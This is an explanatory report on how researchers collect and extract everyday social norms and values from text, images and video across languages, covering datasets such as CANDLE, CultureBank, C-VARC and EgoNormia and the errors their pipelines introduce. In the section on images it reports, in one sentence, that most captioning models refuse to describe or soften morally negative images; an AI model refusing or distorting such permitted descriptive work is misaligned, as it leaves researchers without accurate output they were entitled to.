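# Collecting data on everyday human situations and values across languages and cultures: coverage, bias and moral learning

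## What does it mean to collect human situations and values as data?

AI systems learn much of what they know about human conduct from text, images and video in which people do things and other people react. Some of these records come with a judgement attached, such as "acceptable" or "rude", but most do not. Psychologists were assembling small collections of this kind fifty years ago, and machine-learning researchers now assemble very large ones. Researchers disagree about what to collect, from whom, and what a machine could learn from it.

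A *corpus* is a large collection of text, images or recordings gathered for analysis or training. An *annotator* is a person, or sometimes a model, that describes or judges the items in a dataset. *Coverage* is the share of the world's languages, places, groups and kinds of situation that a dataset contains.

### One event, recorded three ways

Suppose a man laughs at his grandmother's funeral. The event itself is a *situation*, a concrete set of circumstances in which someone acts, including who is present, where they are, what roles they have and what they do. A dataset can only contain a *scenario*, which is a written, pictured or filmed description of a situation.

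The written scenario might be the single sentence "A man laughs at his grandmother's funeral." A photograph of the same moment shows dark suits, a coffin, and a man with his mouth open and his eyes screwed shut, and a stranger might think he is sobbing. Twelve seconds of video with sound would show that he is laughing. In the clip, a cousin at the lectern tells a story about the grandmother's driving, half the room laughs, and the man keeps laughing a little after the others stop. Most people who saw the clip would probably forgive him, but they would have much less reason to if they had read only the sentence. The clip still doesn't show whether he could help it. VICE's *Why some people laugh at funerals according to science* describes an experiment in which participants could not keep a straight face once they heard other people laughing.

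A *label* is the judgement someone attaches to a scenario, such as a yes or no, or a point on a scale. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations, such as laughing at a funeral. Participants rated the combinations on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate". One participant's rating of 2 for laughing at a funeral would be a label.

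A *norm* is a shared expectation in a group about how to behave in a kind of situation, so a single label cannot establish one. Eriksson and colleagues estimate norms by recoding the six points to run from −2.5 to 2.5 and averaging over the participants from each society. The cells in their table have about 54 raters on average but range from 1 to 217, and a cell with one rater records only that person's opinion. Each norm also applies to a behaviour in a particular setting, so *laughter* has no rating of its own. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) gives the example that laughter suits a party and is out of place at a funeral.

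Ratings of this kind capture only part of what people mean by a norm. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, distinguish regularities in what people do, expectations about what others will do, punishments for those who deviate, and ideas about how one should behave. At the funeral, these would be the mourners' quiet, their expectation that others will be quiet, an aunt's glare at someone who laughs, and the belief that one shouldn't laugh. Appropriateness ratings measure the belief but don't record punishments such as the glare.

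A norm usually rests on a *value*, a general aim or ideal, such as loyalty or fairness, that people use to judge actions. One norm can rest on several values. The 90-society survey also asked some participants what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as the main problem with it. The problem they identified was vulgarity for kissing in a job interview and inconsiderateness for laughing out loud in a library. Someone who objects to the funeral laugh may want to spare the family's feelings, or may think the ceremony itself should be solemn. The label is "inappropriate" in both cases, so a dataset that stores only the label doesn't record which value led to the objection.

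Datasets also vary considerably in how much of a situation they record, as the sample items in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) show. An entry from Social Chemistry reads "Saying things that are racist", is labelled bad, and mentions no place or people. The ETHICS dataset pairs nearly identical sentences, such as one in which the narrator blows cigarette smoke towards a child's face and one in which the narrator blows it away from the child's face. Moral Stories gives a setting (Lydia visits a cousin who has just had a baby), an intention, and a kind and an unkind way of acting on it. NormBank attaches explicit conditions, so that carrying a weapon counts as expected if the person is a correctional officer in a prison. The example of laughing at a funeral would fit any of these formats, but only the richer ones have room to record that a cousin had just told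 a joke.

"Most people in this town think it wrong to laugh at a funeral" is a *descriptive claim*. It states what people do or think, and a survey could show it to be false. "It is wrong to laugh at a funeral" is a *normative claim*, which states what is right. Labels make the two easy to confuse. An annotator who marks the laugh as wrong is making a normative claim, but the resulting label supports only the descriptive claim that this annotator judged it wrong. Dataset builders are often explicit about this distinction. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi place *Scruples* (2020), a collection of real-life anecdotes with ethical judgements, in descriptive ethics, the study of the judgements people actually make. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper on Delphi, a system that predicts moral judgements, presents its training data as representative of people's morality and does not endorse particular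 judgements as correct.

### Language, country and culture

Collectors often sort text by language because software can usually detect the language of a page but rarely much else about who wrote it. A country is a political territory, and a culture is, loosely, the habits, norms and meanings that a group shares. Language, country and culture don't always match, so using language as a proxy for country, or country as a proxy for culture, can misclassify writers.

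Several societies share Spanish. Eriksson and colleagues treat Spain, Uruguay and Cuba separately, but a Spanish sentence about a funeral could come from any of them. India is one country with many languages. Its constitution lists 22 and its people speak many more, so a single "Indian" figure for any norm averages over people who cannot read each other's languages. Political borders are no more reliable a guide than language. The survey counts Martinique as a society of its own, although it is part of France and its official language is French, and pools several Caribbean countries into one. None of these choices is exactly wrong, but each determines in advance which differences the data can show.

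A developer who adds a billion words of Spanish to a corpus may not know which Spanish-speaking communities' customs, such as their funerals, the text describes. Norms may also differ between groups much smaller than a country. *Scruples* warns that one community's norms may be inappropriate when applied to another, and this can be true even of two online forums whose members all write in English.

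### Why collect examples at all

Rules are the simplest way to make a machine behave well, but they are hard to write because they need so many exceptions. The man in the clip breaks the rule "Do not laugh at funerals" without giving much offence. An exception for jokes in the eulogy would need its own exception for jokes that fall flat. Fifteen behaviours in ten situations already make 150 combinations. Adding five possible roles for the person acting and four possible relations to the bystanders (illustrative numbers) would make 3,000, before considering the country. The rule-writer also cannot sort behaviours into good and bad beforehand. In an example from Eriksson and colleagues, shouting is prosocial (it helps other people) when it warns them of a threat, but in many other situations people will take it as antisocial.

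Psychologists faced this problem before computer scientists did. In the 1974 study that prompted the American work, Price and Bouffard took 15 acts, including talking, eating, belching and shouting, from detailed one-day diaries that students had kept, rather than from a moral theory. American college students then rated such acts in 15 situations, which made a small grid.

Given enough judged examples, a machine learning system might find regularities that nobody could state as a rule. In remarks summarised by the National Academies, the computer scientist Mark Riedl said that machines will need to learn the culturally appropriate way to make decisions. He thought it nearly impossible to prevent robots from ever doing harm, intentionally or not, and more reasonable to aim for systems that share human values and act in line with them. But a finite set of examples still misses most situations,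 so success depends on whether the system extends the examples sensibly to new cases.

### The EthicsNet Guardians' Challenge

In June 2018 a non-profit called EthicsNet asked the public how to build a dataset of prosocial behaviour. Its contest page, *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, asked for ideas for an equivalent of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people had labelled with the names of the things in them. ImageNet had given computer-vision researchers both training material and a common test. EthicsNet had the fairly modest aim of collecting examples good enough to bring a machine to the level of "a well-raised young human child or friendly dog". In the launch announcement from EthicsNet (2018), its founding chair, Nell Watson, compared what was missing to a storybook for teaching machines as one teaches children.

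The contest ran for eight weeks and offered up to $10,000 in prizes. Judges gave 30 of 100 points for viability and 10 for attention to multiple cultures, and accepted entries only in English. The page lists 176 teams, but three days before the deadline EthicsNet had received entries from almost twenty. The entrants disagreed about where examples should come from. Oliveira's *Adjusted Behaviour* suggested books, scripts and films, on the theory that most of the world's stories contain the same prosocial behaviour. *A developmentally situated approach to teaching normative behavior to AI*, the winning entry by G Gordon Worley III, argued that agents learn ethics by taking part in situations rather than from a fixed dataset.

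The entry *Crowd Ethics* stays much closer to the ImageNet pattern. Its premise is that an expert in moral philosophy could supply a first batch of judgements but would soon run out, because everyday life keeps producing situations in which people rely on intuition and experience. It relies on a crowd because any one person's experience is narrow and possibly biased. Someone searches stock-photo sites for terms like "everyday life" and "people" to gather a large collection of pictures. Many visitors to a web platform then view each picture, describe its main situation in one sentence and mark it as ethical or not. They skip pictures with nothing to judge, such as one of empty shopping trolleys. A picture enters the final dataset only if people generally agree about it, though the entry sets no threshold for agreement.

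*Crowd Ethics* gives ten worked examples, five ethical and five unethical. The ethical ones include a man washing dirty hands, a child brushing its teeth before bed and women washing vegetables. The unethical ones include a man stealing a wallet, a pedestrian crossing on a red light and a man beating a dog with a bat. Three of the five ethical examples have more to do with hygiene than with ethics, perhaps because ordinary decency is seldom recognizable in a still picture. *Crowd Ethics* also concedes that a machine could learn to tell right from wrong and still not act on that knowledge.

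The scheme is simple, so its assumptions are easy to see, and later researchers have tested them. One is that a photograph shows enough to judge. The worked examples already cast some doubt on this. A picture of a child with a toothbrush does not establish that bedtime comes next, and a man with his hand in a woman's purse could be a husband looking for the car keys. An annotator who writes "steals" has inferred the missing facts, and then judges that description.

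The scheme also depends on stock photographs covering everyday life. *Crowd Ethics* asks for snapshots "not directed nor prepared in any way", but a stock photograph of a theft is almost certainly staged, and photographers upload what they expect someone to want. Geographic coverage is a problem too. In the Google post *Introducing the Inclusive Images Competition*, Doshi (2018) wrote that some open image datasets were geographically skewed because of how people had collected them, and that models might do worse on pictures from neglected regions.

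The idea that agreement marks correctness has persisted. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* describes the ETHICS dataset as one of intuitions about unambiguous situations. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset of ethical judgements, still excludes examples on which the evaluators split. This is reasonable in practice, since contradictory labels make poor training material, but agreement only describes the people who happened to answer. In an illustrative case with invented numbers, 100 people judge the pedestrian on the red light, and the platform keeps any picture on which at least 80 agree. Half of them come from a city where 90% of people call the act unethical, and half from a city where only 30% do. Sixty people in all call it unethical, so the picture is dropped, although each city has a fairly clear view. If 90 of the 100 came from the stricter city instead, the count would rise to 84 and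 the picture would enter the dataset as a settled case, even though views within each city had not changed.

EthicsNet later built a browser extension for annotating text, photographs and video on the web. EthicsNet acknowledges on the extension's store page that prosocial behaviour varies across time, geography and culture. Hack4Impact UIUC, a student group that helped redesign the tools, reported that the purpose of annotating had been unclear to users, so they had little motivation to finish. By then other groups had built the first large English datasets of moral judgements.

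### What language models train on

Most of what a present-day language model learns about conduct comes from unlabelled text. In pretraining, the long initial stage, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across trillions of words of web pages, books and other text. For example, a blogger may have written that her brother got the giggles at a funeral and her aunt did not speak to him for a year. Nobody has labelled his behaviour "unacceptable", but to predict how stories like this continue, the model has to learn something about how people react to laughter at a funeral. It picks up such norms in proportion to how often people write about them. Vision-language models, which take images or video together with text, learn largely from captioned pictures, and the captions typically name what is in the picture without judging it.

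Labelled datasets are used after pretraining and are tiny compared with the pretraining text. Lourie and colleagues collected 32,000 anecdotes with 625,000 judgements, which is large for this kind of dataset. Delphi's training collection combined five existing datasets, including 20,948 items from ETHICS. Developers use such datasets to adjust or test a pretrained model. They also train general-purpose assistants on example answers and on ratings of which of two answers is better, and those ratings mix moral judgement with accuracy, tone and helpfulness. So when an assistant replies that laughing at a funeral is rude, the reply may owe more to a blog post in the pretraining text than to any annotator, and it is hard to tell from the outside how much each contributed.

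## How are situations and norms extracted from text in many languages?

The blogger whose brother got the giggles at a funeral recorded a norm without stating it. To turn her post into a database entry such as "It is disrespectful to laugh at a funeral", a developer must choose which sources to search, identify the language of each page, find the passages that describe conduct, and extract who did what and where. The developer then writes the norm as a sentence, merges it with others that mean the same thing, and checks the result. Software does most of this work because people can't read billions of sentences. An error at one step usually carries into the next.

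### Choosing sources

Ordinary web pages are the most plentiful source. *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) describes CANDLE, a system that searched 365 million English web articles for statements about 386 groups, including countries, religions and occupations. For example, it found the statement that Chinese people wear white at funerals because they associate the colour with mourning. Sentences like this are easy to collect because they are already phrased as general claims, but people probably write them mostly when explaining a group to outsiders.

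People who share a norm rarely state it to each other, so *NORMSAGE* (Fung et al., 2022) extracts norms from conversations, where speakers follow or break them. Privacy makes real conversations hard to obtain in bulk, so some of the material comes from the scripts of ten English-language television shows and films, such as *Friends* and *Fresh off the Boat*, which is about a Taiwanese family in America. Most of the material by volume is Chinese text messages, phone calls and online videos.

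Online advice is another source of situations and norms. On Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site, people ask questions such as what to do if a friend is cheating in an exam, and other users vote on the replies. In *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment*, CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese and American norms for the same situations. They translated the situations in Social Chemistry into Chinese, searched Zhihu for each one, and gathered answers to 508,681 questions. More than 80% of Zhihu's users have at least a bachelor's degree, so the answers don't represent Chinese society as a whole.

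Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) built *CultureBank* from social media comments. They collected 720,000 English comments from TikTok posts tagged "#culturaldifference" or "#cultureshock", and later added comments from Reddit, which they found mainly by keyword search. Such comments describe recent and informal habits that an encyclopedia would miss, like the heavy use of mobile payment in China.

*C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a much larger Chinese collection, draws on a more mixed set of sources, including Zhihu, the newspaper *People's Daily*, existing Chinese moral datasets and other websites. It also includes 71,411 rules from Social Chemistry and a second English collection, taken after removing rules that did not fit its framework of Chinese values. These rules, originally written in English, made up 27% of the initial 262,089. Filtering out American rules that seem out of place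 in China does not add the Chinese situations that the American writers never thought of.

*CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 375 papers on culture in language technology and provides a searchable index of them. Of these papers, 320 contributed datasets. The two most common methods are adapting books, image collections or local websites into test questions and annotations, and using a language model to expand or structure material that people or existing texts supply. Dataset builders use established social-science frameworks less often. Chakraborty and colleagues think the field relies too much on coarse stand-ins for culture, and their index records which stand-in each paper used, such as a language or a country.

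### Identifying the language

The five collections described above contain text in English, Chinese or both. A developer who wanted norms from speakers of Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, would first have to find Oromo pages, but most web pages carry no language label. *Language identification* software guesses a page's language, often from short sequences of letters. It does well on many published tests, but those tests tend to contain similar amounts of text in each language. On the web, pages in other languages vastly outnumber those in a rare one.

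Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 pages is in a given language, and that a detector finds 95% of those pages and wrongly accepts 0.1% of all others. In a million pages, 100 are in the language, and the detector finds 95 of them. It also accepts about 1,000 of the other 999,900. The collection then has about 1,095 pages, of which only 95, or about 9%, are in the right language.

Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give the general formula. If *x* is the language's share of all pages, *r* the share of its pages that the detector finds, and *f* the share of other pages that it wrongly accepts, then the correct share of the collection is

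*xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*).

When *x* is tiny, the collection's accuracy depends almost entirely on *f*. Even if the detector in the example found all 100 pages, only 9% of its collection would be correct. To reach 90% while finding 95 pages, it could accept only about 1 in 95,000 of the other pages, instead of 1 in 1,000.

Caswell and colleagues encountered this problem at Google while trying to build a web corpus covering a thousand languages. Their language detectors had a median score of about 97 out of 100 on test data, but human judges found that for many of the rarer languages only about 5% of the collected text was in the right language. Half of the supposed Oromo text consisted of English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because letter sequences such as "essa" are also very common in Oromo. A norm extractor run on that text would have attributed any norms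 in those English sentences to Oromo speakers. Caswell and colleagues proposed word-list filters and a more powerful type of detector, which raised the median share of correct text from 5.5% to 71.2%.

Languages that resemble a very common one are even harder to identify. Detectors readily mistake English for Nigerian Pidgin, and there is far more English on the web. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) addresses such closely related languages, citing the risk that wrongly assigned documents severely contaminate the data for small languages.

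The best recent evidence about real detectors comes from *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, marked up by volunteers who spoke them. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues tested eight widely used detectors on it and on five older test sets. F1 scores run from 0 to 100 and combine how much of a language a detector finds with how much of what it labels as that language is correct. GlotLID, the strongest detector overall, scored 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covers. The best score on the web text was 79.3, from a detector that covers just 68 of the 109 languages. No detector scored above 75 on all six test sets.

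Rates of wrong acceptance matter most for rare languages. On 76 languages that seven of the detectors share, the average rate ranged from 0.1% for GlotLID to 1.4% for the worst detector. These averages depend on the mix of languages in the tests, so they can only roughly predict rates on the web. GlotLID's 0.1% equals the rate in the illustrative example. At 1.4%, less than 1% of the collection in that example would be correct. GlotLID averaged 0.006% on a larger set of 1,351 languages, but for most of the rarer ones its training text was the Bible, which also supplied much of the test.

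A large general-purpose model did not solve the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, scored close to GlotLID on the 76 common languages (91.8 against 93.5) but far lower on African languages (66.6 against 90.6). These scores may be too high. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing detectors to pick the pages that volunteers saw, so text that no detector recognised had little chance of entering the test.

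Some of the mistakes affect records of daily life. *CommonLID* (2026), Common Crawl's announcement of the benchmark, includes a French blogger's greeting in alternating capital and small letters that a detector classed as not being language. People are likely to describe their families and quarrels in informal writing like this, and a pipeline that discards it is left with a larger share of formal prose. The announcement also includes an English reference to an article about Nigerian states that a detector labelled as Dagbani, a language of Ghana.

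### Finding passages about conduct

Very little text describes how people behave. CANDLE filtered its material in stages, and Nguyen and colleagues report the figures for one topic, food in 196 countries.

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Input | 8 billion sentences |
| Names a country or its people | 300 million sentences |
| Makes a general statement | 13 million sentences |
| Is about food | 769,000 sentences |
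| Grouped by meaning | 42,000 clusters |
| Ranked and filtered | 8,800 clusters |

The system first matches names, including forms such as "Colombians". It then applies grammatical rules that keep general statements and drop personal experiences, so "Germans like their currywurst" passes but a sentence about someone's trip to Germany to eat currywurst does not. This is sensible for a collection of common knowledge but an odd way to learn about conduct, because it keeps claims about groups and discards reports of what somebody did, such as the blogger's story about her brother.

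CANDLE uses a model that estimates the probability that one text implies another to identify sentences about food. The model receives a candidate sentence and the statement "This text is about food". To count as being about food, the sentence must score high on food and low on unrelated topics such as politics or business. Nguyen and colleagues therefore did not need to label thousands of training examples.

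A list of moral words is simpler and easier to transfer between languages, but most of the passages it finds are irrelevant. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, looked for passages that use moral values to support a demand. They compiled 3,000 German words, machine-translated them into English, French and Italian, checked the translations by hand, and retrieved five-sentence passages containing at least one of the words. So far they have annotated only the German passages. In the training and development portions, only 18% were moralizing. "Child poverty", for example, can appear in an attack on a mayor for staying silent or in a neutral description of how researchers collected their data. Human readers also found the distinction difficult. Three experts reread the rejected passages in the test portion and added 278 moralizing ones to the corpus.

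Shi and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on 280 hand-labelled TikTok comments to recognise comments about culture. It classified 79 of 100 test comments correctly.

### Extracting who did what, and where

Free-form sentences are hard to search or compare, so Shi and colleagues divide each remark into fields. The eleven fields include the cultural group, the setting, the person acting, the person affected, the relation between them and what each of them does. In the blogger's post, the setting is a funeral, the person acting is the brother, who laughs, and the person affected is the aunt, who responds by not speaking to him for a year. The cultural group is missing because the blogger had no reason to mention it. In tests on 240 examples, the language model that filled in the fields was right 82% of the time.

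Psychologists have used the same technique to study situations themselves. Bhatia, Yang and Cohen (2026), in *The Structure of Social Situations*, gathered more than 20,000 descriptions of two-person interactions from stories written by participants, published fiction, blogs and autobiographical narratives. A generative model coded each description for many features. These included the relationship between the two people, their activity, the location and their goals, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Uses AI to Examine Social Exchanges and Interactions*. The stories covered topics such as family life, work and mishaps with pets.

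Bhatia and colleagues used the coded features to derive a taxonomy with dozens of classes of situation, and related these classes to broader variables from earlier theories, such as conflict, power and duty. The classes come from the texts, whereas Price and Bouffard chose their situations before collecting ratings. The taxonomy is therefore useful for checking which kinds of situation a dataset lacks. However, all the texts were in English, and Carnegie Mellon University notes that short stories probably leave out more complex situations. A two-person format also excludes much of what happens at a funeral, where a laugh that offends one relative may comfort another.

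### Writing the norm as a sentence

A language model usually writes the norm from the selected passage. Fung and colleagues cut their transcripts into five-line blocks and prompted GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to state the norms behind each block. The norms are in English even when the speakers use Chinese, which makes them easy to compare but means there is no Chinese wording of the norms to check in later steps.

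CH-Wang and colleagues use a similar prompt, with two hand-made examples, on the most up-voted answer to each Zhihu question. One question is how to respond politely when someone mentions a funeral in the family. The answer suggests offering condolences and adds that one can pat the person's shoulder or remind them to look after their health during a tiring time. The three resulting norms are that it is appropriate to offer condolences to someone who has lost a relative or friend, to pat someone on the back to show sympathy, and to tell them to take care of themselves though they are sad. The answer presented these as things one can do. Calling them appropriate does not mean that it would be wrong to do otherwise, but a careless reader of the dataset might take the norms that way.

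### Grouping duplicates

People express the same norm in many ways, so counting each wording separately does not show how common the norm is. CANDLE converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups sentences whose embeddings are close. For example, it puts "Fried rice is a popular Chinese dish" and "Fried rice is a famous dish from China" in one cluster, which GPT-3 then summarizes. Across all its topics, CANDLE reduced 1.1 million sentences to 60,000 clusters.

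Researchers have to judge how similar two sentences must be to count as the same norm. Fung and colleagues discard a new norm only if its similarity to an existing one exceeds 0.95, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. A high threshold leaves duplicates in, and a low one merges norms that differ in an important detail, such as whether the mourner or the guest wears white. More recent work sometimes uses a language model to decide. *NormViz* (2026) prompts a model with a candidate norm and a list of others, and has it pick out those with the same core social rule, regardless of wording. This is done to keep norms from the test set out of the training data.

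Matching across languages is harder because the situations have to correspond as well as the words. CH-Wang and colleagues used a multilingual model to pair American situations with Zhihu questions, and kept 3,069 pairs above a similarity threshold. They read a random sample of 100 pairs and found that about 80 were correct matches. They then used a second GPT-3 prompt to pick the most relevant Chinese norm for each pair and compare it with the American one. In the finished dataset, the norms agree in 35% of pairs, contradict each other in 14% and have no relation in 51%, either because the situations did not match or because the Zhihu answer contained nothing relevant. Only 1,491 of the 3,069 pairs therefore allow a comparison between the two countries.

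### Checking the result

The easiest way to check extracted norms is to use a model. In NORMSAGE, GPT-3 checks whether each norm it has written is correct, and whether the conversation follows it, breaks it or is unrelated to it. Fung and colleagues drop norms that score too low on correctness or relevance. This removes some nonsense, but a model that has learned a stereotype from its training text would probably rate that stereotype as correct.

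Human review gives a better idea of how often models make mistakes. Three people with at least ten years' experience of both Chinese and American life reviewed the Zhihu pairs. They had to change both the relation GPT-3 had assigned and its explanation in 38.1% of cases, and around 5% of the norms had no basis in the answer. Current models would presumably do better.

Crowd workers rated the plausibility of CANDLE's statements about five countries on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.50. Nguyen and colleagues note that workers on the platform come mostly from the United States and India, so few of them could judge a claim about France or Germany from experience, though they could look it up. In CANDLE, 1% of the statements were judged offensive by at least one of three raters, compared with 18% and 13% in two earlier collections.

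CultureBank has 11,754 entries from TikTok and 11,236 from Reddit. Four annotators examined 200 samples and judged 93.3% of those from TikTok and 94.0% of those from Reddit to be *traceable*, meaning they could find related information online. They judged about 85% from each platform to be *meaningful* rather than generic. Shi and colleagues chose traceability because self-reported customs are hard to fact-check. Traceability is a much weaker standard than truth, since a popular misconception about a country is also easy to find online.

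The review of C-VARC was the largest of these and, unlike the others, was meant to fit the rules to a framework, China's official "core socialist values". Forty annotators examined 36,000 rules, with two people checking each rule and a third settling disagreements. They removed rules unrelated to the framework and rewrote rules that were incomplete or conflicted with it. Only 204 of the 36,000 conflicted. A language model then reviewed the remaining rules, using the human decisions as examples. The annotators rewrote about 4% of the rules they saw, but about one in six of the remaining rules were rewritten, so the model seems to have made changes much more often. The final 257,609 rules may be useful for training a model to follow the framework. They are poor evidence of what Chinese people think, because rules that conflicted with the framework were changed even if many people hold them.

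### Errors that extraction introduces

Outsiders' stereotypes easily enter these datasets, because outsiders are the people most likely to remark on a custom. A search for "#cultureshock" finds posts by people who were surprised by something, and a search limited to English misses most of what locals say to each other. Shi and colleagues recommend that future datasets record whose perspective each description of a behaviour reflects. NORMSAGE has the same problem. Its norm that Pakistani brides and grooms commonly do not meet until the wedding day comes from *Citizen Khan*, a British sitcom about a Pakistani family in Britain. To test norms of this kind, Fung and colleagues hid the names of the cultures and asked people familiar with both to say which norm belonged to which. They were right about 80% of the time, but this doesn't show that the norms are accurate, because people could match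 a well-known stereotype to its culture just as easily.

Ranking can make the problem worse. CANDLE gives higher scores to statements that set a group apart, so it favours a sentence about white clothes at Chinese funerals over one about people in China wearing coats in winter, though the second describes far more of daily life. A model trained on the top-ranked statements would probably describe China as stranger than it is.

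Extraction can also separate a norm from the situation it applies to. The Zhihu answer about bereavement produced the rule that it is appropriate to pat someone on the back to show sympathy. The rule no longer mentions a death, so it could apply to a stranger on a bus. Losing such conditions can also make compatible norms look contradictory. In a worked example that CH-Wang and colleagues gave to GPT-3, the American norm is that you should attend your friend's wedding, and the Chinese norm is that your friend will understand if you cannot. They labeled these a contradiction, but most people could accept both. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) makes the related point that having a collection of norms does not determine which of them apply to a given scenario.

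Finally, one person's remark can be recorded as a national norm. CH-Wang and colleagues treat the most popular answer to a question as the Chinese view, reasoning that norms are the most widely accepted judgements. Votes give this some support, though people may also vote for an answer because it is funny or well written. NORMSAGE can produce a sentence that begins "In America" from a few lines of a sitcom script. The blogger's post could similarly end up in a database as the claim that families in her country cut off relatives who laugh at funerals.

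Requiring several independent sources helps. CANDLE drops clusters that come from too few websites or consist mostly of copies of one sentence. CultureBank requires at least five comments per entry and records the share that agree. If four of five commenters confirm a custom, its agreement level is 0.8. That figure covers only the five people who chose to comment, so it would be a mistake to read it as 80% of a country.

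## What can images and video show that text leaves out?

A written scenario contains only what its writer thought worth mentioning. The blogger whose brother got the giggles probably did not say how far the brother stood from the coffin, what he was wearing or whether he put a hand over his mouth. People who hold a door, or leave an empty seat between themselves and a stranger, rarely write about it. A camera records such details whether or not anyone finds them interesting.

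### What pictures and film add

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from first-person video, which shows a scene roughly as the person acting sees it. It covers *physical social norms*, which concern how to behave around others in the same space. These include norms of safety, privacy, politeness and cooperation, as well as *proxemics* (the distance people keep from each other) and *legibility* (moving so that others can tell what you are about to do). In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the best answer is to walk to dry ground first instead of stepping in or backing away. That answer depends on where the mud ends, which is easy to see in the video but tedious to describe in text.

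Sound adds information that text leaves out, such as tone of voice. Zellers (2022), in *Grounding Language by Seeing, Hearing, and Interacting*, trained a model on videos by hiding a stretch of speech or sound and having the model choose the right one for the gap. It learned to match footage of cooking popcorn to its noise, and in another clip it seemed to use social cues, with neither clue available in the subtitles.

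A careful writer could describe much of what a video shows, so Rezaei and colleagues tested how much is lost when a text description replaces the video. Each of their 1,853 questions offers five possible next actions and five justifications. Models received the question alone, with a text description written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, or with frames from the video. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a model chose both the right action and the right justification.

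| | Question only | With text description | With video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2 | 14.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 30.7 | 45.3 |
| o3-mini | 15.0 | 41.5 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1 | not tested | 53.7 |
| Humans | | | 92.4 |

Every model tested on both scored higher with video than with the description. But o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored about twice as high as GPT-4o from the same descriptions, so the text contained a good deal of information that GPT-4o didn't use. The scores therefore don't quite support Rezaei and colleagues' conclusion that language is fundamentally limited in capturing things like spatial relations and visible emotion.

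*NormViz*, a benchmark of still images, reports the opposite result. Replacing each picture with a short description raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 22.7% to 45.3%. The descriptions were the prompts used to generate or find the pictures, such as "A pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice", so they named the detail that mattered. Words seem to convey a visible norm well when the writer already knows which detail matters, but a picture also keeps details that nobody has yet recognized as important.

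The human score of 92.4% is probably slightly inflated, because a question entered the test only if two people agreed on its answer. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Most of the tested models' errors came from misjudging norms, and fewer than a quarter came from misperceiving the scene. In one of the stranger errors, Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook a scene for a leg-press exercise and offered to help with the lift. *NoRA* (2026), a newer first-person benchmark, requires models to connect visible facts to reasons and to possible next actions.

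### What a frame cannot show

Suppose a photograph shows a man gripping a woman's arm on an icy pavement. It doesn't show whether she asked for help, whether they are married or strangers, or whether she slipped a moment earlier. Viewers can only guess his intention from his posture and face.

*NormViz* used GPT-4o to score written norms from 0 to 10 on how well a picture can show them. The score gave up to four points for how clearly a picture can represent the norm, three for how easily a viewer can tell following it from breaking it, and three for needing little extra context. *NormViz* excluded norms that scored below 7. A picture cannot show "Remain humble" or the use of honorific titles for elders. A norm about the bride's family giving a Japanese tea set failed because a picture does not show which family gave it. The three source collections held 7,463 norms and the finished benchmark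 covers 1,140, though merging duplicates and rejecting poor pictures also reduced the number.

Adding a sentence to a picture can supply what the picture leaves out. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and Jin, 2026) paired 8,444 images with 21,977 written actions, so that people judged several actions against the same picture. It also recorded whether each judgement rested on the text, the image or both. Given two actions for the same picture, models picked the one people had found more acceptable only 53% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, even when the average human ratings differed by at least one point out of five. The same models still scored high on a broader ranking measure, so a good overall score can hide a failure to use the picture.

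Researchers who want to test vision alone have to avoid pictures that need text to explain them. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) used only 600 images from a collection of 4,640 synthetic image-text pairs, choosing ones that a viewer could judge without the text. This isolates vision better but leaves out situations in which the judgment depends on consent or history.

### From a picture to a norm

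A developer first has a model write a caption for a photograph. Object-detection software marks the people and things in it, and a model uses these to infer the setting. Dark suits and a lectern suggest a funeral, but they could also indicate a conference. A language model then matches what is happening to a norm. Large vision-language models can do all of this in one pass, which saves work but makes it harder to tell which step caused an error.

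Captions can omit or soften the moral content of an image. In *MoralCLIP*, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) found that most captioning models refuse to describe morally negative images or tone them down, and chose a small model that would describe them accurately. Zellers ran an object detector on film stills and then had people write questions about the scenes. Why and how questions made up 38% of the total, and a list of detected objects cannot answer them.

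For *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) had people write captions for a comic strip in which Goofus behaves badly and Gallant behaves well. The American children's magazine *Highlights* has published the strip since 1946. One annotator described two boys at a salad bar, one on crutches and the other smiling as he put salad on the first boy's plate. The instructions allowed "The boy is frowning" but ruled out "The boy is sad", which separates observation from interpretation. The team then gave GPT-4o the description, the strip's own text and whether the behaviour was good or bad, and had it choose the two most relevant of 27 principles, such as being responsible. In a check of 100 items, reviewers accepted at least one of the two principles 93% of the time and both 61% of the time.

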